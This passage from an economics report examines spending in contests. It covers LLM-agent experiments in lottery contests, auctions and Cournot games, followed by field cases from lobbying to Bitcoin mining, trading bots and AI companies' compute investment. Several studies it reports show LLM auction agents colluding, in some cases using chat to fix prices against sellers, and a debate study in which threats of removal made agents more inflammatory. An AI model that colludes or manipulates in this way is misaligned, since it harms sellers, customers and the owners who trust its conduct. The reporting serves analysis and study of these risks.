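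The evidence on contests comes from one experiment with the payoffs of a lottery contest, a few auctions in which losers pay, and a larger number of games that resemble contests in some respects.

### Two Gemini agents and a shared prize

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro bid for shares of a network's capacity. Each agent gets a share of the capacity equal to its share of the total bid, and pays its bid in full. Its profit therefore equals the expected profit in a lottery contest for a prize worth V, the value of the whole capacity, although the game involves no luck.

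In the simplest version, the prompt gave each agent the profit formula and an instruction to maximize its profit in the current round only. The agents gave best replies and, apart from small random deviations, reached the Nash equilibrium. So the model can calculate a best reply when the prompt includes the formula and limits the goal to current-round profit.

Another prompt asked for the highest total profit over several rounds, and the agents changed their bids very slowly. Their behaviour depended on their random first bids. When Yao and colleagues left out the number of rounds, the agents wavered between short-term and long-term play, and their behaviour varied a lot between models.

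The agents showed clear restraint only with a longer prompt that covered ten rounds. It explained that if all the agents cut their bids by the same factor, their shares stay the same and their costs fall. It set low-bid cooperation as the goal, suggested bidding far below the Nash level as a signal, and instructed the agent to match low bids and punish high ones.

In the worked case, the capacity was worth 2 to each of two agents. Both began at the Nash bid of 0.5, and then one cut its bid to 0.1 and the other to 0.2. The table adds two outcomes for comparison.

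| Situation | Bids | Profits | Dissipation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 50% |
| After the first cuts | 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.57 and 1.13 | 15% |
| Both at the lower bid | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.90 and 0.90 | 10% |
| One exploits the other | 0.1 and 0.35 | 0.35 and 1.21 | 22% |

The lower bidder decided to stay at 0.1. It wrote that its profit of 0.57 was more than the 0.50 it had earned at the start, and predicted that its rival would come down to 0.1 after seeing that both could earn 0.90. But the rival was already earning 1.13, so matching the lower bid would have reduced its profit in that round. The lower bidder could have earned 0.93 by bidding 0.43, so staying at 0.1 made sense only if it led to higher profits in later rounds. Over three successive runs of ten rounds, the agents' profits did end up close to the highest total the game allows.

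Yao and colleagues describe this behaviour with a payoff in which each agent adds θ times its rivals' profits to its own, minus a penalty for unequal bids. For two equal agents in this contest, the resulting bid is

(1 − θ)V / 4

This is the formula for spiteful agents in a lottery contest, with the sign reversed. Bids of 0.1 correspond to θ = 0.8, so an agent values a dollar of its rival's profit at 80 cents of its own. The formula describes the bids but doesn't explain them, because the researchers inferred how θ changes from the same kind of bids and reasoning that θ is meant to explain.

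Most of the result came from the prompt, which gave the agents the insight, the goal, the opening signal and the rule for responding. The agents only had to decide how far to cut and how long to wait. The plainer multi-round prompt is a better test of whether restraint arises without help, and there the agents mainly showed caution. Three runs with one pair of agents are also too few to estimate how often such agents would cooperate, although Yao and colleagues report similar results with other models.

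With more than two agents, cooperation still worked if every agent could see every bid. When they saw only the total, cooperation failed and their bids became erratic. An agent needs only the total to calculate its best reply, so Yao and colleagues conclude that the agents are not entirely rational and have some built-in notion of fairness. A simpler explanation is that an agent instructed to match low bidders and punish high ones needs to know what each rival bid. The version with only totals also hid the number of rivals, which makes it harder to work out a fair bid.

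Agents racing for the $1 million bounty usually wouldn't see their rivals' computing bills or the total. Even full information may not curb their spending, since people in a shared-prize contest who had not been advised to cooperate spent more once they could see their rivals' choices.

### Retaliation and the last round

Yao and colleagues also tested Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and each unit earns less as total output rises. Two agents gradually cut their output from the Nash level of 5 to the jointly best level of 3.75. When the researchers made one agent's rival overproduce, the agent raised its output to 5, then returned to 3.75 after the rival cut back. The agents began to produce more in the ninth of ten rounds and played an exact best reply in the last. If one firm earned slightly more per unit than the other, the agents still behaved alike, but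 once the gap passed a certain size, they abruptly switched to best replies.

These findings may not carry over to the contest. In Cournot competition, when a rival produces more, the most profitable response is to produce less, so an agent that responds by producing more is giving up profit to punish its rival. In the contest, if a rival raises its bid from 0.1 to 0.35, the best reply rises from 0.35 to 0.49. An agent maximizing only its current-round profit would therefore raise its bid too, and would look as if it were retaliating.

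Other experiments suggest that last-round behaviour depends on the model. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games, including several versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model in the network experiment, also stopped cooperating altogether in round ten. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in that round, while OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round.

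*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) studied a harsher game in which agents choose each period whether to attack, and a single attack ends the game. The agents ran on GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, with 80 games in each version.

| Version | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of periods | 65% |
| Three agents | 81% |
| Two agents that know there are ten periods | 100% |
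| Two agents that can exchange public messages | 43% |

Agents have less reason to hold back in this game than in a series of contests, because an attack leaves no later period in which to retaliate. They have even less reason in a single bounty, where the only round is also the last. Nothing in these experiments suggests that agents competing once, without messages or advice, would spend much less than the equilibrium amount, except perhaps models that cooperate in the last round anyway.

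The type of rival also matters. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, a 2026 study of simulated firms, two language-model agents kept prices above the competitive level. When a language-model agent instead faced a program that always plays its best reply, prices stayed close to the Nash level. An agent that would limit its spending against a copy of itself might therefore spend normally against a conventional trading algorithm.

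### Auctions in which losers pay

In *Learning from Synthetic Labs*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran all-pay auctions with OpenAI's GPT-4 models as the three bidders. In each round, every bidder learned its own value for the prize, with each whole-dollar amount from $0 to $99 equally likely, and then chose a bid. The researchers prompted the bidders to maximize long-run profit. After each round, the bidders saw all the bids and could revise their plans. Five runs of 15 rounds produced 225 bids.

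Of these, 213 were below the bidder's own value, 10 were equal to it and 2 were above it. So nearly every bid could at least have made a profit. But this is a very forgiving standard, because the equilibrium bid for a bidder with value v is

2v³ / (3 × 99²)

which is only $8.50 for a value of $50, and about $50 for a value of $90. A bidder that valued the prize at $50 and bid $40 would count as bidding below its value while spending almost five times the equilibrium amount.

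Shah and colleagues also ran auctions in which only the winner pays its bid. The average equilibrium bid in these auctions is $33, twice the all-pay average of $16.50. The models' all-pay bids tended to be the lowest of the four formats tested, but the difference from their bids in the auctions where only the winner pays was not statistically significant. Perhaps the models didn't fully account for having to pay when they lost. The bids also varied widely, which could hide a real difference, and the models sometimes deliberately randomized their bids to be less predictable.

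*Exploring multi-agent interactions in the dollar auction*, which Broadley and Huang wrote for a weekend programming event in October 2023, covers a better-known trap. Pairs of GPT-3.5 agents played the dollar auction 50 times, bidding in 5-cent steps. The prompt made winning the main objective and allowed collaboration, collusion and deception, but the agents rarely bid more than $1. In the 11 conversations that Broadley and Huang read closely, agents proposed splitting the winnings, agreeing on a maximum bid or paying the other not to bid. Agents offered to split the winnings in six of these conversations and succeeded twice.

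These agents were not especially good at the game. In earlier trials against a person, the same model bid up to $1, stopped, lost the dollar and then did it again. When prompted to think step by step, it sometimes recognized the trap and declined to play. The low bids may reflect the conversation and the model's tendency to stop at $1 more than an understanding of when to quit.

*Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) reports that models without special training for the game also tended to give up early in a war of attrition, though they quit somewhat later when conditions changed during play. Quitting early can be an equilibrium choice, but it lets a more stubborn opponent win the prize without holding out for long, and a developer could easily make an agent more stubborn.

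Contestants can do badly by dividing their resources poorly as well as by spending too much. In Colonel Blotto, each player divides a fixed budget between several battlefields, and the larger force wins each one. People beat language models in a tournament described in *Not Yet* (2026), both when people outnumbered the models and when the numbers were equal. The best human entries concentrated on five battlefields without abandoning four weaker ones. The models' entries were valid and plausible but poorly matched to what the other players did. Because the budget was fixed, the tournament doesn't measure how much models would choose to spend.

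### Bidding errors when only the winner pays

Ordinary auctions are less like contests because losers keep their money, but they make errors easier to measure. When the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, the best strategy is to bid exactly what the prize is worth, whatever anyone else does. People usually bid too much, but Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, found that four older models bid too little in auctions with three bidders and values between $0 and $49.

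| Model | Average error, sealed bids | Average error, rising price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

In the rising-price version, the agent only had to decide at each price whether to stay in or leave. Every model made smaller errors, although the payment rule was the same. With sealed bids, a prompt that laid out the possible outcomes roughly halved the errors. These results are hard to reconcile with Teo's prediction. Any auction textbook gives the best strategy for a second-price auction, so a model may have the solution in its training data and still not use it.

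Agents can also overbid. If a prize is worth the same to everyone but each bidder has only a rough estimate of its value, the bidder with the most optimistic estimate tends to win and overpay. In *How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium*, agents running on ChatGPT and DeepSeek bid too aggressively when their estimates were high. They lowered their bids to allow for this risk, but not enough. Feedback on past results reduced the overbidding. An owner whose agent competes for a prize of uncertain value, such as the lead in a new market, has more reason to worry about overbidding than about the underbidding seen in second-price auctions.

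### Restraint as collusion

When bidders in an auction collude to keep bids low, their gain comes from the seller. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) compared two sets of opening instructions under identical auction rules, in which two agents bid and the higher bidder won and paid its bid. The experiment had 24 runs of 300 rounds each. Average profit per bidder was 0.6 percent of the prize's value with one set of instructions and 11.5 percent with the other. Assuming one of the two agents always won the prize, the seller received about 99 percent of its value with the first set and 77 percent with the second.

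Prompt wording can also make agents more combative. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) warned agents that the loser of a debate would be removed from the platform, and the agents boasted more and used more inflammatory language. A fair judge reduced this behaviour. The study measured tone rather than spending, but an owner who threatens to replace an agent unless it wins gives it a similar prompt.

Agents don't always need instructions to collude. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, the agents were told only to maximize profit, and many used an optional chat to fix prices. OpenAI's o3 then read the game logs and scored each game out of 10 for signs of illegal conduct. Of the games with xAI's Grok 4, 75 percent scored 7 or more, compared with 23 percent for GPT-4o and 19 percent for Grok 3 Beta. The scores are a rough guide at best, since they all come from o3, which was also one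 of the models being scored.

*Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* found signs that language-model bidders coordinated in small repeated auctions even without chat. Bidding became competitive again as the number of bidders rose, much as adding a third agent made attacks more common in Chupilkin's game. Two agents that meet repeatedly are therefore more likely to hold back than ten agents with different owners competing for a bounty.

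Some apparent collusion may just be poor trading. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) set up markets with 11 buyers and 11 sellers in which either side could make offers. Human traders in a classic experiment of this kind soon settled near the competitive price, but markets of GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro agents never fully did. An unusual price is weak evidence of collusion if the same agents would miss the competitive price without colluding, so their messages and written reasoning matter as evidence too.

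Whether the restraint does harm depends on what the spending would have bought. In the network game, the bids are payments to the operator. When total bids fall from 1 to 0.2, the agents keep 0.8 that would have gone to the operator, but nobody saves any resources. Yao and colleagues call the low-bid outcome socially optimal because they count only the agents' profits. If the bids were electricity used for duplicate work, the same cut would save resources.

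Whether the software company's customers lose when agents agree to do less work depends on how the bounty is paid. If the company pays for the best repair received by Friday, agents that all agree to do the minimum still collect $1 million, and customers get a worse repair. If it pays for the first working repair and nine agents are duplicating the tenth's work, customers lose only if the agreement delays the repair. For a serious security flaw, even a short delay could cost more than the computing that the agents saved.

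### Stronger models and real budgets

Better models should make fewer calculation errors. The more capable models that Zhu and colleagues tested were already close to the best strategy in second-price auctions, but that strategy is the same whatever rivals do. The best outlay in a contest depends on what rivals spend, so knowing the theory is not enough if they don't follow it.

In Struski and colleagues' markets, GPT-5.4 agents achieved only 36 to 67 percent of the possible gains from trade, while agents using the smaller GPT-5.4 mini achieved 79 to 91 percent. The larger model's agents often improved their offers by one cent at a time and failed to close profitable deals. This is evidence against assuming that a market of stronger agents will reach equilibrium by itself, but the study wasn't designed to measure the effect of model size, so it doesn't prove that stronger agents trade worse.

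In the contests and auctions, a bid was also only a number in the agent's reply. An agent racing for the bounty uses resources as it works, by running another search, testing another repair or starting ten more copies of itself, and it may never decide on a total. Broadley and Huang's dollar auctions show the difference on a small scale. Twenty of the 50 games never finished, mostly because the agents kept discussing the game without bidding, even after 30 messages. Their recorded bids stayed low, but every message used computing that was not included in those bids.

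A closer test would subtract each agent's computing costs from its winnings and let the agent decide when to stop. It would also have to withhold the formula that sets the chance of winning, since an agent trying to fix software can only estimate how much another hour will improve its chances.

Results for one model may not hold for its successor either. In Affonso's cooperation games, the cooperation rate of OpenAI's small models fell from 50 percent with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent with GPT-5 Nano. The rate for Google's models rose from 8 percent with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 percent with Gemini 3 Flash. Scores for competitive play varied much less between models, but they covered four games and don't show how much any model spent in the all-pay auction. After an upgrade to a newer model, an agent could hold back far more or far less than before, even if the prompt and the contest stay the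 same.

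## Spending measured in the field, from lobbying to trading bots

Field estimates of the dissipation rate range from a small fraction of 1 percent to more than 200 percent. Some of that variation reflects real differences between contests, and the rest comes from measurement problems, because researchers seldom observe both the prize and everything rivals spent on it.

### Why lobbyists spend so little

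The economist Thomas Stratmann estimated that $192,000 in political contributions from the American sugar industry in 1985 decided a vote in the House of Representatives. The vote brought the industry more than $5 billion in subsidies over five years, so the contributions were about 0.004 percent of the subsidies. Marginal Revolution's *The Tullock paradox* (2006) gives this as one of many examples of the paradox, which is that people spend very little to influence governments compared with how much governments hand out.

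Such comparisons exaggerate the gap. Growers have to produce sugar to collect a subsidy, so it isn't all profit, and contributions leave out lobbyists' salaries. *Informational lobbying* (Lerner, 2020) compares the car industry's $70 million of lobbying with an American new-vehicle market worth nearly half a trillion dollars in 2019, a ratio of about 0.01 percent. But the rent is the profit that favourable rules would add, not total sales. If that profit were 1 percent of sales, the prize would be about $5 billion and the dissipation rate 1.4 percent.

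That is still very low. Del Rosal (2019) reviews the field in *Empirical Evidence on Rent-Seeking Costs* and concludes that dissipation is far from complete. The true figures may be somewhat higher than those recorded. *The social cost of contestable benefits* notes that data are scarce and that people deny having sought rents.

Perhaps political spending is low because it buys little. The political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere takes this view in Cato Unbound's *What Is the Place of Corporate Money in Democratic Politics?* (2013). He divides donors into investors, who expect something in return, and consumers, who give because they value taking part in politics. Companies are investors, but few invest much. Honeywell, the largest corporate contributor in 2012, gave $3.2 million. If small contributions reliably earned enormous returns, every large company would make them, but many make none.

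In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder collected statistical tests of whether campaign contributions affect legislators' votes. About three-quarters of the tests found no significant effect, or an effect in the wrong direction. Bombardini and Trebbi (2019), in *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, list lobbying's effect on policy among the main unresolved problems.

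In Tullock's formula, a weak effect of money means a low r. If r were 0.02, even a large number of equal rivals would together spend only 2 percent of the prize, because voters, ideology and luck would almost entirely determine who wins. A few donors could still do spectacularly well. According to Cato Unbound's *How Political Institutions Constrain the Power of Corporate Money in Politics* (2013), some donors get nothing for a substantial effort while others win a great deal for very little. Suppose a $1 million campaign has a 2 percent chance of securing a favour worth $60 million. It returns $1.2 million on average, but anyone who studies only the winners will see a return of 60 to 1.

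Ansolabehere judges that political spending earns about the same return as other investments (*Empirical Assumptions about Rents*, Cato Unbound, 2013). If he is right, the dissipation rate depends on what counts as the prize. Companies' political spending is tiny compared with everything the government hands out, but roughly equal to the value of the part it can change.

Tullock had two other explanations, which *Where are the Rent Seekers?* supports. Politicians who sell favours too openly have to answer to voters, and members of an interest group rely on one another to do the spending. This second effect can be strong. Suppose two industries of ten firms each compete in a lottery contest for a rule worth $1 million to the industry that wins. A firm that spends another dollar receives only a tenth of the benefit, so it behaves as if the prize were worth $100,000. The two industries spend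 $50,000 in total, compared with $500,000 if each were a single company.

In *The Political Advocacy Paradox* (Cato Unbound, 2013), Francesco Parisi gives a less convincing explanation for the low spending. In highly decisive contests, rivals sometimes stay out, and if they all stay out, nobody claims the rent. But contestants who are indifferent between entering and staying out expect zero profit, so on average they must spend the full value of the rents that are claimed. For total spending to be only 1 percent of the value on offer, 99 percent of that value would have to go unclaimed, and the sugar growers did claim their rents.

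### A lottery for mobile phone licences

A lottery run by the US Federal Communications Commission, which licenses the use of the airwaves, was much closer to the textbook contest. Between 1984 and 1989 the commission gave away 1,408 licences to operate mobile phone networks. Each citizen could enter once in each local market, after showing the technical and financial ability to build a network. *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (Hazlett, 1998) describes "application mills" that prepared the necessary engineering and financial documents for thousands of supposed telephone companies. Dentists, lawyers and accountants bought entries, and many speculators pooled theirs in partnerships, according to New America's *The Art of Spectrum Lobbying* (2007).

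Hazlett counts nearly 400,000 applications, or about 280 for each licence, while New America counts more than 320,000 tickets. Drawing on a 1993 study he wrote with Robert Michaels, Hazlett estimates that applicants wasted between $500 million and $1 billion, which works out at $1,250 to $2,500 an application. He says the Treasury lost several times this sum by giving the licences away, and that loss is a rough measure of the prize. If "several" means three to five, applicants dissipated between 20 and 33 percent of the prize.

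With free entry, total spending should have been close to 100 percent of the prize's value. An entry cost $2,000 and was worth $8,000 on average, so more people should have entered. The limit of one entry per citizen in each market probably explains the gap. People who already knew about the lottery and had the paperwork could not enter again, so further entries had to come from people who had never considered running a phone company.

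The applications produced almost nothing useful. They didn't help build any networks, and because winners resold their licences, they didn't even determine who would operate the networks. Congress replaced the lotteries with auctions in 1993.

### Penny auctions

The website Swoopo, which opened in Germany in 2005, ran commercial auctions similar to the dollar auction, and its customers lost real money. Each bid cost a nonrefundable 75 cents, extended a countdown and, in most auctions, raised the item's price by 15 cents. The last bidder when the countdown reached zero could buy the item at that price.

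Each bid in a penny auction is a bet that nobody else will bid. If the item is worth $100 more than its current price, a 75-cent bid breaks even when it has a 0.75 percent chance of being the last. In *The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in Penny Auctions*, Augenblick (2016) proves that in any equilibrium that continues beyond the first few moments, every bid breaks even on average, so customers together pay no more than the item is worth. He then compares what customers paid in 166,379 auctions with Amazon's price for the same goods, when Amazon sold them.

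| Prize | Auctions | Average payment as a share of the prize's value |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer goods | 147,589 | 133% |
| Cash | 2,187 | 204% |
| Packages of bids for later auctions | 16,603 | 299% |
| All | 166,379 | 151% |

The cash auctions give the clearest evidence because bidders know what $100 is worth. Swoopo lost money on slightly more than half of its auctions but made enough on the long ones to earn a total profit of about $26 million. The bidders' spending was over-dissipation in expectation, which no equilibrium allows. Their losses were mostly a transfer to Swoopo, and the resources lost to society were the bidders' time and the cost of running the site.

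The longer an auction lasted, the more bidders lost on each bid. Early bids roughly broke even in most auctions, but in the late stages a 75-cent bid had an expected return of only 18 to 24 cents. People who enjoyed winning or gambling would have overbid by the same amount throughout. Augenblick finds signs of both motives, but attributes the growing losses to the sunk-cost fallacy, the tendency to continue because of what one has already spent. By his rough estimate, each dollar a bidder had already spent in an auction affected their behaviour as much as a one-dollar increase in the item's value. The effect almost disappeared in the most experienced bidders, who made a small profit.

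Software placed 62.5 percent of the 13.4 million bids for which Augenblick has details. Customers gave the site's BidButler a price range, and it bid for them within that range whenever the countdown was about to end. The program did not take past spending into account, but customers chose the range and could extend it. Auctions became less likely to end as bidders' sunk costs mounted, whether or not the BidButler was allowed, so automation neither created the problem nor eliminated it.

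### Applying for research grants

Scientists spend time competing for grants. A survey of leading American universities found that faculty members spend 8 percent of their working time, and 19 percent of their research time, preparing grant proposals. Gross and Bergstrom (2019) cite these figures in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* and then ask how the research lost to writing proposals compares with the research that the grants support, which the figures cannot show.

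Gross and Bergstrom model a competition in which each researcher has a project of some scientific value and chooses how strong a proposal to write. Better projects make strong proposals easier to write, and the agency funds the strongest proposals. In the simplest version, reviewers rank proposals perfectly. The researcher with the weakest funded project then gives up research worth as much as the project itself to write the proposal. If that project has value v*, a researcher with a better project of value v gives up research worth v*²/v to write an equally strong proposal, given how the model relates proposal strength to lost research. Researchers whose projects are worth less than v* don't apply.

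If winning a grant also brings a private benefit v₀, such as prestige or promotion, applicants put in more effort and the cost rises to (v₀ + v*)v*/v. The table applies these formulas to the paper's main example, in which project values range from 0.25 to 1 and v₀ is either zero or 0.25.

| Share of researchers funded | Research lost, as a share of the value funded | The same, with a private benefit of 0.25 |
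|---|---|---|
| 45% | 58% | 87% |
| 15% | 78% | 105% |

In the last case, the competition prevents more research than it funds. Researchers still don't lose by applying, because their prize includes prestige. If it didn't, the loss would approach 100 percent of the value funded as the agency funded fewer projects.

These rates are illustrative, since Gross and Bergstrom did not take their values from data. They also show that when grants are scarce, less reliable reviewing can reduce the waste, because researchers gain less from perfecting a proposal if reviewers cannot tell the difference. The table already includes their assumption that applicants recover a third of their effort by sharpening their ideas. That share may be too high for some applicants. *Reforming competitive global public health funding* reports that organizations in that field can rarely reuse the material from a failed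 proposal.

The model predicts that the effort put into grant applications depends on the value and number of the grants, and hardly at all on the application form. Experience gives this some support. In 2014 Australia's medical research council halved the length of its applications, and researchers spent more time on them than before. Reducing the work needed for each page had the same effect as making computing cheaper in a lottery contest, where rivals buy more computing and spend as much as before.

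### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners compete in a lottery contest with a published prize. Their machines guess randomly at a number that passes a test, and the first miner to find one adds a block of transactions to the record. Since April 2024 the reward has been 3.125 new bitcoins plus transaction fees. The software adjusts the difficulty of the test about every two weeks so that a block appears every ten minutes on average, however many guesses the miners make. More computing therefore changes who gets the new bitcoins without producing more of them.

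At a price of $60,000 a bitcoin, the 144 blocks of an average day pay out $27 million before fees. If miners spend only $15 million a day in total, an additional machine earns far more than it costs, and somebody will install one. Each new machine lowers the earnings of all the others, until another is no longer worth buying. If the price of bitcoin then halves, the reward halves too, and owners switch off the machines that no longer earn enough to pay for their electricity. Miners' total cost follows the reward with a delay, because ordering machines takes time and owners keep running the machines they already have as long as these cover their power bills.

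As in other lottery contests, greater efficiency doesn't lower this total. Miners use more efficient chips to make more guesses for the same power bill, and the difficulty rises to match. Bitmain's S9 mining machine, released in 2016, used about 98 joules of electricity per trillion guesses, and its S21, released in 2023, used about 17.5. Yet the network consumes far more electricity than it did in 2016, because the price of bitcoin has risen so much.

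The website Digiconomist estimates miners' electricity use from their income by assuming that they eventually spend 60 percent of it on electricity, so its figure can't be used to estimate the dissipation rate. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance instead surveyed mining companies with nearly half of the network's computing power. Its *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) estimates that, as of mid-2024, the network used 138 terawatt-hours a year, about 0.5 percent of the world's electricity. The median company paid $45 per megawatt-hour for power, and $55.50 including its other running costs.

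At those prices, miners spent about $7.7 billion a year on running costs, including about $6.2 billion on electricity. The new bitcoins were worth about $10.3 billion a year at the mid-2024 price of roughly $63,000. Running costs alone came to about 74 percent of the prize, or slightly less if the prize includes transaction fees. Buying the machines took up much of the rest, so total spending was probably not far below 100 percent of the prize. These estimates use median costs and the bitcoin price at a single moment, and a sharp rise in that price would lower the percentage until miners had time to expand.

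This spending is partly useful because it protects the record. Anyone who wanted to rewrite recent transactions would need more computing power than the honest miners have. But the prize determines the amount of protection, and nothing ensures that this amount matches what users need.

The owner decides how much to spend when buying machines and signing power contracts. The machines only make guesses. Some companies let software switch machines off when electricity becomes expensive, but the company chooses the threshold.

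### The race between trading algorithms

In financial markets, a firm can profit by being a few millionths of a second faster than its rivals. When the price of a stock-index future rises in Chicago, shares of a New York fund that tracks the same index are briefly still for sale at the old price. The fastest trader buys them at the expense of whoever made the offer, and slower traders gain nothing.

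Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim examined this pair of markets in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but it was about as profitable in 2011 as in 2005. They estimated the total profits at about $75 million a year for this pair alone. Meanwhile, Spread Networks had spent around $300 million on a straighter cable between Chicago and New York, which cut the round trip from 16 to 13 milliseconds. The cable cost about four years of those profits, although its customers could also use it for other trades. Microwave links were soon faster.

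In their model, firms keep investing in speed until their total spending equals the prize, so the dissipation rate is 100 percent. That rate follows from the assumption of free entry, not from measurement. Even the prize is hard to measure, because ordinary market data record completed trades and leave out the traders who arrived too late.

Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill solved this problem in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022) by obtaining the messages that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange on 43 days in 2015, including failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel. For a typical large share, a race occurred about once a minute and most often lasted between 5 and 10 millionths of a second. The average race was worth only about half of the smallest possible price change. But races made up about a fifth of all trading, and if other stock markets resemble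 London's, the total prize is around $5 billion a year worldwide.

Nobody has a comparable figure for spending, since trading firms don't publish what they spend on speed, so we can only guess from theory. Six firms accounted for more than 80 percent of the wins and losses in London. In a lottery contest, six equal firms would spend 83 percent of a $5 billion prize, or about $4.2 billion a year. If the biggest investor in speed always won, they would spend the whole $5 billion on average. A lasting advantage for one firm would reduce either figure.

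Software decides whether to enter each race, because no person could react in time. Sending one more message costs almost nothing. Owners spend mainly on cables, microwave towers, chips and engineers, and they decide on that spending months or years in advance. An algorithm that raced less often would therefore barely reduce its owner's costs.

Traders may compete to buy computing power as well as speed. In *Financial Epiplexity*, Noguer i Alonso (2026) models markets in which some patterns are visible only to traders with enough computing power. A trader's advantage fades as rivals' computing budgets grow, so each may have to keep buying more computing power to keep its position. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure costs, but it suggests that this contest could continue after signals between exchanges travel as close to the speed of light as possible.

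### Arbitrage bots

In blockchain trading, software does more of the spending. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions, like Bitcoin's, and some blockchains also run programs that act as exchanges. When two of these exchanges quote different prices for the same asset, a bot can buy on one and sell on the other within a single transaction. The first bot to do so makes the profit, and later bots' transactions fail.

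In *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019), Philip Daian and colleagues studied how bots competed to have their transactions processed first on the blockchain Ethereum. Miners usually put the highest-fee transactions first, so bots watched one another's pending transactions and repeatedly resubmitted their own with higher fees. The losers' transactions still went into the block, where they failed, and the losers paid for the computing done up to that point. Daian and colleagues counted more than $6 million of revenue from the simplest kind of arbitrage alone.

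This is an all-pay auction in which losers pay only part of their bid. One might expect the discount to lower total spending, but in theory it doesn't. Suppose two bots each make one secret bid for a profit of $1,000, and the loser pays a tenth of its bid. If b is a bot's bid and F(b) is the chance that its rival bids less, breaking even requires

F(b)(1,000 − b) = (1 − F(b)) · b/10

Both bots randomize their bids so that each expects to break even on any bid up to $1,000. Together they therefore pay $1,000 in fees on average, the same as if the loser paid its whole bid. The loser's discount makes both bots bid more aggressively.

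The real bots could see and answer each other's bids, so they could hold back. Daian and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which two bots raise their bids by only the required minimum and keep more of the profit, and they report that real bots moved towards such small raises. Either way, the fees are a transfer to the miners, but society loses the block space and computing that failed transactions use, and the effort that goes into building faster bots.

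This loss can be very large on newer blockchains, because a failed transaction costs so little. Many bots now send a constant stream of transactions without waiting to see a price difference. Each transaction checks for a difference when the blockchain runs it and stops if there is none. The research company Flashbots reported in *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* (2025) that such bots used more than half of the computing capacity on several large networks built on top of Ethereum, while paying less than a tenth of the fees. On Solana, another blockchain, they took up about 40 percent of the block space.

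*First-Spammed, First-Served* (2025) links the growth of failed transactions to a March 2024 upgrade that made these Ethereum networks much cheaper to use. It also finds that bots seldom offer higher fees to get ahead and prefer to send duplicates of the same transaction. A lower fee saves the bots no money, just as cheaper computing saves none in a lottery contest. If the fee falls by 90%, they can make ten times as many attempts for the same total spending, and each attempt still uses as much of the network's capacity as before.

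To calculate a dissipation rate, researchers would have to divide everything the bots' owners spend, including on servers and programmers, by the revenue from their successful trades. A bot's share of a network's capacity does not measure this rate, and the owners keep much of the spending and revenue data private. The low fees suggest that most of the cost falls on other users, who compete with the bots for space and pay more for it when the network is busy.

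The owner of such a bot writes its rules and decides how much money to put in its account. The software then chooses when to try, how often and at what fee, thousands of times a day, without further approval. A bot with accurate estimates stops when another attempt would cost more than the expected winnings. A bot that overestimates its chances can keep paying for failed transactions until the account is empty or the owner notices.

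## The compute race between AI companies

AI companies are using more and more computing and electricity in their data centres as they compete with each other. This is the closest existing case to a race between AI agents that acquire resources for themselves, though people still approve the purchases. The sums are far larger than in any contest measured so far.

### What the companies spend

In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital investments such as data centres and the chips in them. That was 84 percent more than in the same quarter of 2025, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The companies have also raised their spending forecasts for the whole of 2026 since January.

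| Company | Forecast in January ($ billion) | Forecast in October ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| All four | over 640 | 720–740 |

These totals are only a rough guide to spending on AI. Amazon's figure includes warehouses, and Meta (2026) counts the principal it repays on finance leases. The totals also leave out other large investors such as Oracle.

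The spending has outgrown the companies' spare cash. In its *Annual Economic Report 2026*, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, expects the four companies and Oracle to spend over $1 trillion on AI in 2025 and 2026 combined. Their spending is growing faster than their earnings, and some of them have started to borrow. AI firms raised $243 billion by selling bonds in 2025, up from $79 billion in 2023, according to *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026).

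*Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) cites the International Energy Agency's estimate that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's total, and its projection that this will more than double by 2030. The 2024 figure is three times what Bitcoin miners used, but it covers every kind of data centre, including those that store email and stream films. It also predates most of the current build-out. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, the four companies invested more than four-fifths as much as in all of 2024.

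### A race for a few dominant positions

*The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026) models AI investment as a contest between firms that expect a few of them to dominate the market. A firm that invests more raises its own chance of becoming dominant and lowers its rivals' chances. Because each firm ignores this harm to its rivals, together they invest more than the technology's returns justify.

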